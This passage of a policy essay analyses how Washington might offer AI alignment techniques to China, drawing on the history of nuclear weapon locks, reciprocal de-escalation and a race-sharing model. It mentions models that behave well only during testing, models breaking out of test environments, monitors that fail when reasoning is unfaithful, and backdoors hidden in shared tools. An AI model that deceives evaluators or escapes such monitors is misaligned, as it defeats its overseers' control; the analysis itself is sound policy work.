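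The two governments would struggle to agree on what counts as a genuine threat, because each would be tempted to classify the other's strengths as threats. A model that can break into a power company, for example, is both a security threat and a commercial achievement. Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, complained about this in a commentary for the state portal China.com.cn on 30 September, asking whether Americans judged a technology by its use or its owner. In Xie's view, safety claims are used to justify restrictions on China, and the wish for restrictions makes the claims more useful.

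Setting conditions can also be a way to avoid talks. Chinese officials could always say that an American audit was not independent enough, or that a proposed definition favoured American companies. The September meeting took place even though the United States had not fully met either condition, which suggests that the conditions were an opening position.

### How Washington reads Chinese initiatives

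American officials treat Chinese proposals with similar suspicion. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and said China was willing to share its experience and products, particularly with developing countries. China's action plan that month also called for platforms to share best practices in AI safety. Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organization a year later.

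Washington treated China's AI organisation as a rival alliance. In August 2026 the newsletter Forward Future described a State Department draft warning 35 countries, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan, that they might lose their place in an American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's. The Center for American Progress calls the Chinese organisation Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's AI supply chain initiative. It also points out that Xi asked in his opening speech for AI to remain secure, controllable and always under human control, and that this got much less attention than his remarks on openness.

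Americans have fair reasons to be cautious. A body that China founded and hosts would give China influence over the rules, and Chinese analysts similarly fear that American standards would favour Americans. China also does less on safety than its speeches suggest. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers of general-purpose models had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

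China's free models get a similar reception. Chinese officials present them as a way of sharing AI with the world, and the commerce ministry said in its September statement that American companies could use them too. Bessent concluded, according to ABC News, that the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China. He may be right about the commercial motive. Giving a model away wins customers and influence, so China would have reason to do it even if it cared nothing for other countries, and Americans can learn little about Chinese goodwill from it.

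Americans also suspect that Chinese promises on safety are a way to get chips. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, the two governments came to their first AI talks, in 2024, expecting different conversations. The analysis recommends that Washington reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. Under such a deal, the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Beijing might see the same deal as a fair test of whether Americans care more about safety or about their lead.

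Carnegie noted that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had found the results similar to his company's. It did not conclude that Chinese safety work was a pretence. Clark works for the American company that Chinese commentators distrust most, but he could still recognise good Chinese work because he had his company's results to compare it with. Officials judging the purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization have no similar basis for comparison.

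## Nuclear weapon locks: shared with the Soviet Union, withheld from China and Pakistan

American officials told the Soviet Union about the permissive action link (PAL), a coded safety lock for nuclear weapons, two decades before Reagan offered to share missile defences that did not exist. The United States refused to share the PAL with China and, later, with Pakistan. Jason Matheny has since used the PAL as a model for AI.

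Jeffrey Ding compared these decisions in a 2024 study that drew on archives and 20 interviews. His fourth case was post-Soviet Russia, which accepted American help in securing its nuclear weapons and materials. Ding wanted to explain why states help rivals with nuclear safety in some cases and not in others. He did not set out to explain what rivals conclude from the help, but his cases offer some evidence on that question and are the closest precedent for offering alignment techniques.

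### What the lock does

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without a code. The troops who look after the weapon do not know the code, and their superiors release it only when the president authorises the weapon's use. Early American PALs had codes of only a few digits. Later ones take longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) cites a weapons designer's view that bypassing a PAL should be extremely difficult.

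Bellovin, a computer-security researcher, says the lock guards against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies. He identifies the allies as the original reason for it. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop the allies from using them. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was on the tour, pressed for a technical solution. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe.

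A PAL does nothing to prevent an accidental explosion, which is the job of safety devices such as the wire in the W47's core.

### How Washington told Moscow

The Soviet Union learned about the locks in stages. A magazine article touched on the subject in 1961. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech he meant Soviet officials to notice. American specialists also briefed Soviet counterparts around Pugwash meetings, held by an informal network of scientists concerned with nuclear war, and at a meeting in Chicago in 1963.

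The Americans shared the idea of a coded lock but kept their hardware, circuits and codes to themselves. Soviet engineers learned that such a lock was feasible and that the United States thought it worth having. Because they had to design their own, they did not need to check an American device for hidden faults or show anyone how a Soviet warhead worked.

Some US officials still objected because they feared that the Soviet Union would put safer weapons on higher alert in a crisis. At the time, Soviet leaders kept control of many warheads by storing them apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, often under separate guards. Bringing them together took time, which gave the United States some warning. With reliable locks, Moscow could hand out the warheads early and still decide whether anyone used them. This would reduce the danger of an officer acting alone but could allow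 a faster deliberate attack.

American experience gave the objectors some evidence, since PALs had made it easier for the United States to leave its own bombs on alert aircraft in Europe. Those who favoured telling Moscow could reply that a Soviet officer who fired without orders would kill Americans whatever the alert level. Neither side could measure the danger of higher alert levels or of an unauthorised launch, and the officials who thought an unauthorised launch was worse prevailed.

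Soviet forces later used coded blocking devices, particularly on long-range missiles. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western analysts doubted that its older short-range weapons had them. In a September 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What Moscow may have concluded

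There is little evidence of how Soviet officials judged the American motives. Two of the main American histories of the locks, one by Dan Caldwell and the other by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, appeared in 1987, when Soviet officials could hardly discuss such things freely. Their likely views can only be inferred from the circumstances.

The American briefings were weak evidence of goodwill. A hostile American government would also have wanted to prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch, and it would have given up very little by describing the idea. The locks the Americans put on their own weapons gave Soviet leaders more reason for reassurance. Moscow badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the locks meant that West German forces could not use American bombs without a code from Washington. By installing them, Washington also risked offending its allies, since it was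 treating them as a danger. But the locks were still only modest evidence of goodwill, because a government that cared nothing for Soviet fears might have installed them to keep control for itself.

By giving the speech, McNaughton also admitted that the United States had worried about its control of its own weapons. But he spoke six months after Kennedy had ordered the locks, so a Soviet analyst could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

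The one possible trick for a suspicious Soviet general to worry about was an American attempt to slow Soviet retaliation, since a lock can delay an authorised launch. The general could avoid that by having Soviet engineers build a lock that opened quickly, or by not using one.

Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks on their nuclear weapons, so their later adoption of them does not show that they trusted Washington. During the Cuban crisis, Soviet commanders on the island had short-range nuclear weapons, and only orders from Moscow kept them from firing. Suppose a historian thinks there was a 30% chance that Soviet leaders trusted American motives, and that they would have adopted locks with 90% probability if they did and 80% if they did not. Learning that they adopted locks should raise the historian's estimate of trust only to about 33%. If Chinese laboratories adopted an American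 method for catching deceptive models, we would likewise learn very little about their opinion of the United States.

### China asks for the lock

China asked the United States for help with PALs before any was offered. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts how Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in 1982. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. They also gave him the request, which he took to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

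The legal case for withholding the locks from China was weaker than it may appear. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested in 1964. American secrecy laws were also an obstacle, and officials had their own reasons for caution.

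A country that asks a rival for nuclear weapon locks admits that it may need them. China took that risk and others. In June 1990 it let five Americans visit Lop Nur and other weapons sites. According to Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, the Chinese knew that three of them worked in or with intelligence. When Chinese weapons scientists came to the United States in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

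Hecker made two trips to China that year and found reasons to help. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making weapons reliable and left safety mostly to operating procedures. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which means that if the explosive around the core goes off at any single point, there is no significant nuclear blast. Hecker recommended that the two countries' laboratories begin with basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and also work on securing nuclear materials and on weapon safety.

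The State Department approved only the work on non-proliferation and nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised every contact, and most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Clinton administration refused to share PALs with China partly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. China would have had secrets to protect too, because engineers who fit a lock to a warhead need to know how the warhead arms.

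Hecker's account does not make clear how China privately reacted to the refusals. Chinese scientists kept returning and raising weapons safety, so they did not treat a refusal as final. They also had much to gain besides locks, and Hecker came to believe that they wanted above all to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research.

By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with PALs, but they had no proof. He has since found Russian sources that describe cooperation between Russian and Chinese weapons institutes from 1992 onwards. These sources contain a good deal about weapons physics but little about safety or security. If the suspicion was right, the US refusal did not keep PALs from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn what China did with them.

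Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he promoted these exchanges and ran the laboratory at the centre of the later spying accusations. But he includes facts that hurt his case. While he and four colleagues were visiting China's main weapons institute in October 1994, the institute tested a nuclear device without telling them, as part of its work on more advanced warheads. The hosts could be sincere about cooperation while building weapons to use against their guests' country.

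RAND concluded from the PAL cases that experts need a history of contact before they can cooperate, and thought the lack of one had impeded sharing with China. Hecker's evidence only partly supports this. By 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists had known each other for more than a decade, and some were very friendly, but they lacked permission from Washington.

### The Cox Report

The permitted work grew for a few years. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a system for protecting nuclear materials. Then the House committee led by Christopher Cox, which had first investigated American satellite companies, widened its inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. The committee concluded in its report that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

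A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no sign yet that the theft had led to any modernisation of China's deployed forces. Scholars at Stanford judged several of the Cox Report's conclusions unwarranted. The Jeremiah panel also urged the government to consider the potential safety value of contacts between the laboratories when assessing them, but few people in Washington listened amid the political uproar. American officials discouraged further contact, and China broke it off.

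In early 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons institute, who wanted to resume cooperation. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of Chinese weapons research, required a letter from a senior American official stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, whose agency oversaw the American weapons laboratories, tried several times to get one. His colleagues in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded them that the United States had not benefited.

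Qian's demand mattered because of the harm the report had done in China. Hu told Hecker that it had damaged the institute, Qian and himself. Chinese media spread the accusation that the country's bombs were based on stolen American work, and much of the public believed it. Scientists whom the country had honoured as pioneers found that even their relatives and friends doubted them. Qian wanted the Americans to withdraw the insult in writing, but they never did.

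Their experience suggests that, besides looking for goodwill, weakness or a trick in an offer, a receiver may ask what the sender's politicians will later say about those who accepted it. Chinese AI companies already face American accusations of distillation. An engineer at one of them who installed an American safety tool might expect a congressional committee to cite it as proof that Chinese AI depends on American work.

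American laboratories did resume work on nuclear security with China's civilian institutes after the collapse, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two sides improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first regarded nuclear terrorism as an unlikely and largely foreign problem. They changed their minds only after several visits and workshops, which used examples from the attacks of September 2001 and from nuclear material that the Soviets had left in Kazakhstan. Persuading Chinese experts who now think of uncontrollable AI as an American problem might take similar patience. A nuclear security training centre created jointly by the two governments opened near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear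 security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### Pakistan and the kill switch

American officials debated sharing locks with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. The second debate was urgent. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* reports that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that summer.

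According to the New York Times article that Lewis excerpts, many of the American government's nuclear experts wanted to offer Pakistan PALs because they considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Their legal case was stronger than it had been with China, since Pakistan first tested a weapon three decades after the treaty's cut-off date. Some officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. RAND adds that American policymakers feared firmer control might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, a worry officials had also raised about the Soviet Union.

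Pakistan objected because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. They had reason to worry about American motives, because the United States had spent years trying to roll back Pakistan's nuclear programme before deciding this was unrealistic. With a hidden switch, it could have achieved much the same result during a war with India, when Pakistan would have had no time to replace the locks.

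These accounts don't show that any American planned such a switch, but Pakistani engineers would have struggled to rule it out. Designers build a PAL to resist people who take it apart to learn how to defeat it. Making it harder to examine keeps thieves out better, but also leaves its new owner less able to verify it. American engineers could have offered to explain every component, but that would have revealed more about their own weapons, which some officials in Washington feared.

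One proposal avoided most of these problems. After the 1999 coup in Pakistan, a friend of Jeffrey Lewis argued in a newspaper article that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs. Pakistani engineers could then have built locks without American parts, much as the Soviets had. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks, which their own engineers developed.

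Pakistan did accept some American help. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarises the New York Times report, which found that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help secure the arsenal. Pakistan's reluctance to reveal important details may have made the help less effective. CJR (2007), a journalism magazine, complained that the newspaper had held back the story for three years. As a result, for most of that time only a small group of Pakistani officials could have drawn any conclusion about American intentions.

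The Stimson Center, an American research organisation that favoured a larger programme, noted that Pakistan had said it did not need foreign assistance and would not tolerate it. A government can evidently say this in public and still accept some help in private. American officials should keep this in mind if Beijing publicly dismisses an AI safety proposal, because Chinese engineers may still want the technique.

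Pakistan's reaction is the clearest example in these cases of a receiver suspecting a trick. It is also evidence that the form of the offer mattered. Pakistani officials feared what might be inside an American device, not the idea of a lock, so they could object to the device and still develop locks of their own.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A PAL is a separate device that engineers can add to a weapon that already works. Many alignment techniques change how developers build the AI system in the first place. Other nuclear safety measures resemble these techniques more closely:

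| Nuclear measure | How engineers apply it | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Fit it to a finished weapon | Controls on who can use or copy a finished model |
| Guards, sensors and accounting | Put them around the weapon or material | Sealed test environments and monitors |
| Explosive that fire or impact is unlikely to set off | Redesign the warhead and test it | Training a model to pursue its developers' goals |

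The lock is the least like an alignment technique, because it keeps the wrong people from using a weapon that has no aims of its own. An AI developer could stop every thief and unauthorised user and still have a model that breaks out of its test environment. Matheny's call for a PAL for AI therefore expresses a hope for similar assurance more than it describes a similar mechanism.

Monitors and sealed environments are more like the lock because developers can often add them to a finished model. A government could describe how such a system works and let its rival build one, as the Americans did with the Soviets, so the rival would not have to trust foreign code. But these tools are not fully separate from the model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning accurately reflects how the model reaches its decisions, which depends on how the developers trained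 it. A monitor that detects faults in today's models may also miss those in next year's, whereas a lock keeps working on the same weapon for decades.

The nuclear record is much less encouraging for safety measures built into the warhead's design. The United States never agreed to work with China on warhead safety, although scientists in both countries had suggested it. China made the improvements alone, and claimed that its last nuclear test, in July 1996, demonstrated an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. Hecker cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang's finding that the final series of tests led to safer, smaller and lighter warheads. The reduced size and weight make it easier to put several on one missile. An American who had helped make the warheads safer could hardly have avoided helping to make them smaller and lighter too.

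The Soviet route also worked because competent engineers could build a coded lock from a one-sentence description of the idea. Nobody could build a reliable model from the sentence "Train the model not to deceive its developers." The useful knowledge is which training runs failed, how the engineers noticed and what they changed. Hecker thought Chinese weapons scientists cared more about how Americans did research than about any particular secret, because the secret would soon be out of date and the method would last. Chinese AI engineers would have the same reason to prefer the method, and an American team that taught it to them would also be teaching them how to build more capable models.

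## How the channel, audience and terms change the message

Soviet engineers heard about the idea of a coded lock for nuclear weapons and built their own, while Pakistani officials feared what might be hidden inside an American one. A state offering alignment techniques can likewise choose how to deliver them, who makes the offer and what to ask for in return.

Suppose again that the United States has a method for catching models that behave well only during testing. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each kind of offer would push Beijing towards each interpretation:

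| The same method, offered differently | Goodwill | Fear of its own systems | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government publishes it | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |
| The government gives it to China privately | Considerably | Considerably | Considerably |
| An American company gives it to a Chinese one | Slightly | Considerably | Moderately |
| American scientists explain it at a meeting | Slightly | Moderately | Slightly |
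| The government swaps it for a Chinese method | Moderately | Slightly | Moderately |
| The government offers it if China slows down | Slightly | Moderately | Considerably |

### Publishing the method or offering it privately

If the United States published the code for its alignment techniques, Chinese engineers could examine it without telling anyone they were interested. Engineers in Europe, Singapore and competing American companies could examine it too, and any of them might find a backdoor and announce it, so a hostile government would be reluctant to hide one in published code.

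Publishing an alignment method is weak evidence of American goodwill, because publication is not addressed to China and American researchers publish such methods all the time. If Beijing initially thinks the United States is benign with probability 0.3, and a benign United States would publish a particular method with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.8, publication should raise Beijing's estimate only to 0.33.

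A private offer is a decision about China in particular. In the earlier example it raised the same belief to 0.63, because a hostile government would rarely make one. It can also include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as which kinds of deception the method still misses. Officials would be unlikely to volunteer those unless the problem worried them, so a private offer is also better evidence of fear. But only Beijing's own engineers could check the software, and Beijing might wonder why Washington did not want anyone else to see it.

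If Washington made its offer on television rather than privately, other governments would hear it too. They might blame China for the next AI accident if Beijing refused, so Chinese officials could suspect that Washington wanted a refusal. A private offer lets them accept or decline without embarrassment.

The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It describes this as giving up one second of lead time to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes. It concedes that some methods also make models more capable, and suggests removing the details that do so. Removing them would weaken the main advantage of publication, because a suspicious reader would want to know what had been removed.

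According to the essay, government agencies would likely publish only if a law forced them to. Beijing could then learn little about officials' intentions from any one publication. But a law is harder to reverse than a policy, so it would give Beijing some protection against a less friendly administration.

Washington could also publish the method's code and then privately offer Chinese engineers a week with the people who built it. Outsiders could check the code, and the visit would show that Washington had China in mind. But everyone else would get the code too, including people who want to evade the method.

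### The proposal that both countries publish

Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments jointly declare that new research on alignment and model control should be public, and commit to publishing their own. It reasoned that better control methods give no country a lasting advantage, and that a country that keeps the best one to itself only makes it more likely that another will lose control of an AI system.

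The Center also considered what would happen if the Americans published and the Chinese did not. It thought the United States might still want to share some safety practices, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control. Sharing could bring a further benefit if Chinese developers built the American methods into open models, which people all over the world download. The Center limited its proposal to alignment and control, and said the United States had every right to guard its other technology.

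If one-sided publication benefits the United States, even a hostile American government would have reason to do it, so Beijing could not take it as proof of goodwill. This does not weaken the Center's case, which rests on shared interests rather than trust.

Beijing would learn more from a commitment to publish everything, if it could check that the commitment was kept. Suppose the United States has ten new methods, and any American government would gain from publishing eight of them. The other two also strengthen Chinese AI, so a benign government would still gain a little from publishing them, but a hostile one would lose. The benign government publishes all ten and the hostile one publishes eight. But Beijing doesn't know how many methods there were, so it cannot tell a government that published eight out of eight from one that held two back. Outside reviewers could help if they had access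 to the laboratories' unpublished work, as METR had when it read Anthropic's unpublished data, but Beijing would have to trust the reviewers.

The two governments settled for less that month, agreeing only on the incident channel and further talks.

### Who makes the offer

A company knows its own models, so an offer from OpenAI would be good evidence of what had gone wrong there. But OpenAI could not promise anything about export controls or war, and it sells products that compete with Chinese ones. If Washington had to license the transfer, Beijing could learn something about the US government from the licence.

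Scientists can explain a method and answer hard questions without seeming to make a diplomatic demand. Sheehan suggests discussing sensitive subjects in official talks and the rest in "Track II" dialogues, in which experts meet without representing their governments. But a rival could mistake the scientists' goodwill for the state's. American and Chinese weapons scientists were friends for years while Washington refused to let them work together on warhead safety.

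An unofficial messenger can also find out how a rival would react to an offer before anyone makes it. American University's *Norman Cousins* describes how Cousins, a magazine editor, helped broker peace between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev around the time of Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963.

A government's offer is the best evidence of national intentions because only a government can commit the state. It is also the most likely to attract attention from Congress and the Chinese security services.

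### A gift, an exchange or a condition

An exchange may seem less like a trick than a free gift does, because the rival can see what the sender gets in return. It also suggests that the sender respects the rival's work, and China has work to offer. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Sheehan adds that the United States could learn from China's system for registering and testing models. The drawback is that an exchange gives each side a closer look at the other's laboratories.

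Conditions can make an offer look like a trick, especially if the sender asks its rival to slow down. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, showed this suspicion in July when it argued that China is behind in AI and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. It predicted that the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed new rules, and compared this to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. A Chinese official could easily make the same argument about an American proposal.

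Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for safety measures because safety work requires people to keep wanting to solve the problem. A laboratory that installed a monitor only to get chips might switch it off once the chips arrived.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager, examines a different bargain, in which the leader in a technology race shares knowledge and the laggard stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons.

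In the model, two states are trying to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. One starts several discoveries ahead. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, the race ends.
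4. Otherwise, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either breaks the pact, sharing ends for good and each state does whatever research it would have done without a deal. The pact is self-enforcing if each state expects to lose more from its collapse than it would gain by cheating.

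In one numerical example, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and a tenth of discoveries are transformative AI. The leader therefore needs 25 rounds on average to win. A laggard that stays out saves the cost of research and avoids an average loss of 0.25 a round from its own accidents. Each discovery it receives is worth 0.45 a round to it, and the leader loses the same amount because it no longer has the discovery to itself. In return, the laggard gives up the chance to win 1 a round and accepts a loss of 4 a round once the leader succeeds.

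Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the gap:

| Leader's advantage | Would the leader keep the pact? | Would the laggard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | No | Yes |

A laggard only one discovery behind won't stop racing because its chance of winning is too good, while a leader three ahead won't keep sharing because it has too little to fear from a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when ordinary AI discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth less, a laggard far enough behind will stop racing with or without a pact.

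Lower stakes can make a sharing deal harder to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the leader no longer wanted to share, whatever the gap between it and its rival, because it had too little to fear from losing the race.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes fails where sharing knowledge would work. While the laggard accepts money, the leader pulls further ahead and can eventually stop paying, because the laggard has no hope of catching up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

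The pact does not require either state to believe that the other is benign, but an offer would still reveal something about the gap between them. In the example, a leader three discoveries ahead would not make an offer. If Beijing had thought it was that far behind, it would learn from an American offer that the gap was smaller, and it might decide to keep racing. The model leaves this out because both states know the gap from the start.

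Stafford and Trager tested what happens when one side cannot see whether the other is cheating. If the laggard could do research in secret, it might still prefer not to when accidents were likely or transformative AI was a long way off. If the leader could hide discoveries, the two could agree on a transfer every few rounds. But a leader that had made no discoveries for a while might have nothing to share, and the laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating.

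The main historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet drafts, and from 1967 the superpowers added promises of help with civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one scholar, Dane Swango, denies that the treaty exchanged this help for a commitment not to build weapons. They also cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

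Alignment techniques alone would probably give China little reason to stop building advanced AI, because a country that had stopped would have little need for a method of controlling it. To make the bargain worthwhile for China, Washington would have to share useful AI technology too, which Congress would like even less. China may also be too close to the United States in AI to accept. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, wrote that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later, and that the gap in performance was shrinking.

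### Small steps that invite a reply

A state can also help first, without conditions. In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called GRIT, or graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side announces a small friendly step, carries it out and invites the other to respond. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger.

Osgood reasoned that rivals already copied each other's hostile moves, so they might copy friendly ones too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper report, quotes him as saying that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image".

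The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists his rules. The sender should take greater risks only as the rival responds, and should vary what steps it takes and where. It should announce each step beforehand as part of a deliberate policy, but the rival should not be able to predict the next one. It should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz argued in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) that a genuine initiative could invite a response but never demand one, and that the sender should present its plans clearly to reduce the rival's fear. For alignment techniques, his advice to be open seems better than Osgood's advice to use surprise, because a Chinese laboratory would need time to examine American software and might take an unexpected delivery for a ploy.

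Washington could publish a test for a familiar fault, then invite Chinese engineers to reproduce the results, and later share a newer monitoring method. If a benign government were 1.5 times as likely as a hostile one to take each step, the probability Beijing assigns to American goodwill would rise from 0.3 to 0.39, then 0.49, then 0.59. But a hostile government that had planned the whole sequence as a deception would also take every step. If any government that took the first step was certain to take the others, the later steps would add no evidence, and Beijing's estimate should stay at 0.39.

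The best-known evidence for GRIT comes from 1963. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers five days later, and the two countries agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. That summer they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) adds that both sides reduced defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons.

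It is hard to know how much of this Kennedy's announcement caused. Both leaders had been through the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier and had reason to be conciliatory whatever the other did. The Soviets had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, before the speech. Kennedy also gave up relatively little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could continue testing underground.

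Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book without telling Bundy, but if Bundy was right about the planning, 1963 was a weak test of a deliberate sequence of initiatives.

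By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed West German objections, the approaching American election and the administration's fear that public hopes were rising too fast. The Soviets had also begun to propose their own steps, and Washington had to respond or risk losing the goodwill. If Washington published alignment methods one at a time, Beijing might similarly reply with an awkward proposal, such as adopting Chinese testing standards.

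### The price of being more convincing

Washington could reduce China's fear of backdoors by letting Chinese engineers inspect everything before they installed it. In the earlier example, China should install an American monitoring tool only if the chance of a backdoor is below 0.2. If Beijing starts at 0.3, and an inspection would find a backdoor 80 per cent of the time, a clean result should lower its estimate to about 0.08. If the inspection would find one only 40 per cent of the time, a clean result would leave the estimate just above 0.2, and China should still refuse.

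Inspection works best on ordinary software. If the monitor is an AI model, it consists largely of billions of numbers that engineers cannot simply read to find a hidden instruction. Washington could instead explain how to train such a monitor and let China build its own, but that would teach Chinese engineers more than a finished monitor would. Either way, they would learn what the method misses. Even if the code hid nothing, Beijing could still suspect that Washington wanted to slow China down or was frightened of its own models.

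Starting with small steps limits what the sender loses if the rival takes advantage. But it takes time, and the models may change enough in the meantime to make the method obsolete. Small steps also do little to rule out a long-running deception, and Quek's experiment suggests that a first step can be too small to convince anyone.

Consistency may matter more than the technique. In the earlier example, new chip controls in the week of the offer lowered the probability Beijing assigned to American goodwill from 0.63 to about 0.49. If Washington had held back, that probability should have risen to about 0.90, because the example assumes that a benign government is five times as likely as a hostile one to hold back, but only four times as likely to make the offer.

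Pausing new controls would mean giving up whatever they would have achieved, and American officials who want to keep their lead may think that is too much to concede. A pause could also strengthen the suspicion that Washington fears its own systems, since Chinese officials might wonder why the Americans had become so accommodating.

Some consistent policies would be easier to defend at home. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix security flaws in open-source code, which would protect Americans as well as everyone else. Doing so would also be fairly good evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to hack Chinese networks would be closing some of its own ways in. American intelligence agencies would presumably object for that reason.

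Washington could also prove that American developers use the technique themselves. This would answer the suspicion that it was meant only to burden Chinese companies, and would partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand for rules that bind American firms. The government would have to require its use and let outsiders verify compliance, which would slow American developers and reveal some of their defences. Beijing could still fear a backdoor in the version it received, and might take widespread American use as further evidence that American models need the technique.

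Each country's specialists could check the other's claims by watching a demonstration. Brundage and Werner mention the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Chinese specialists could choose some of the tests and watch an American laboratory run its monitor on one of its own models. They would still see only the models the laboratory agreed to show them.
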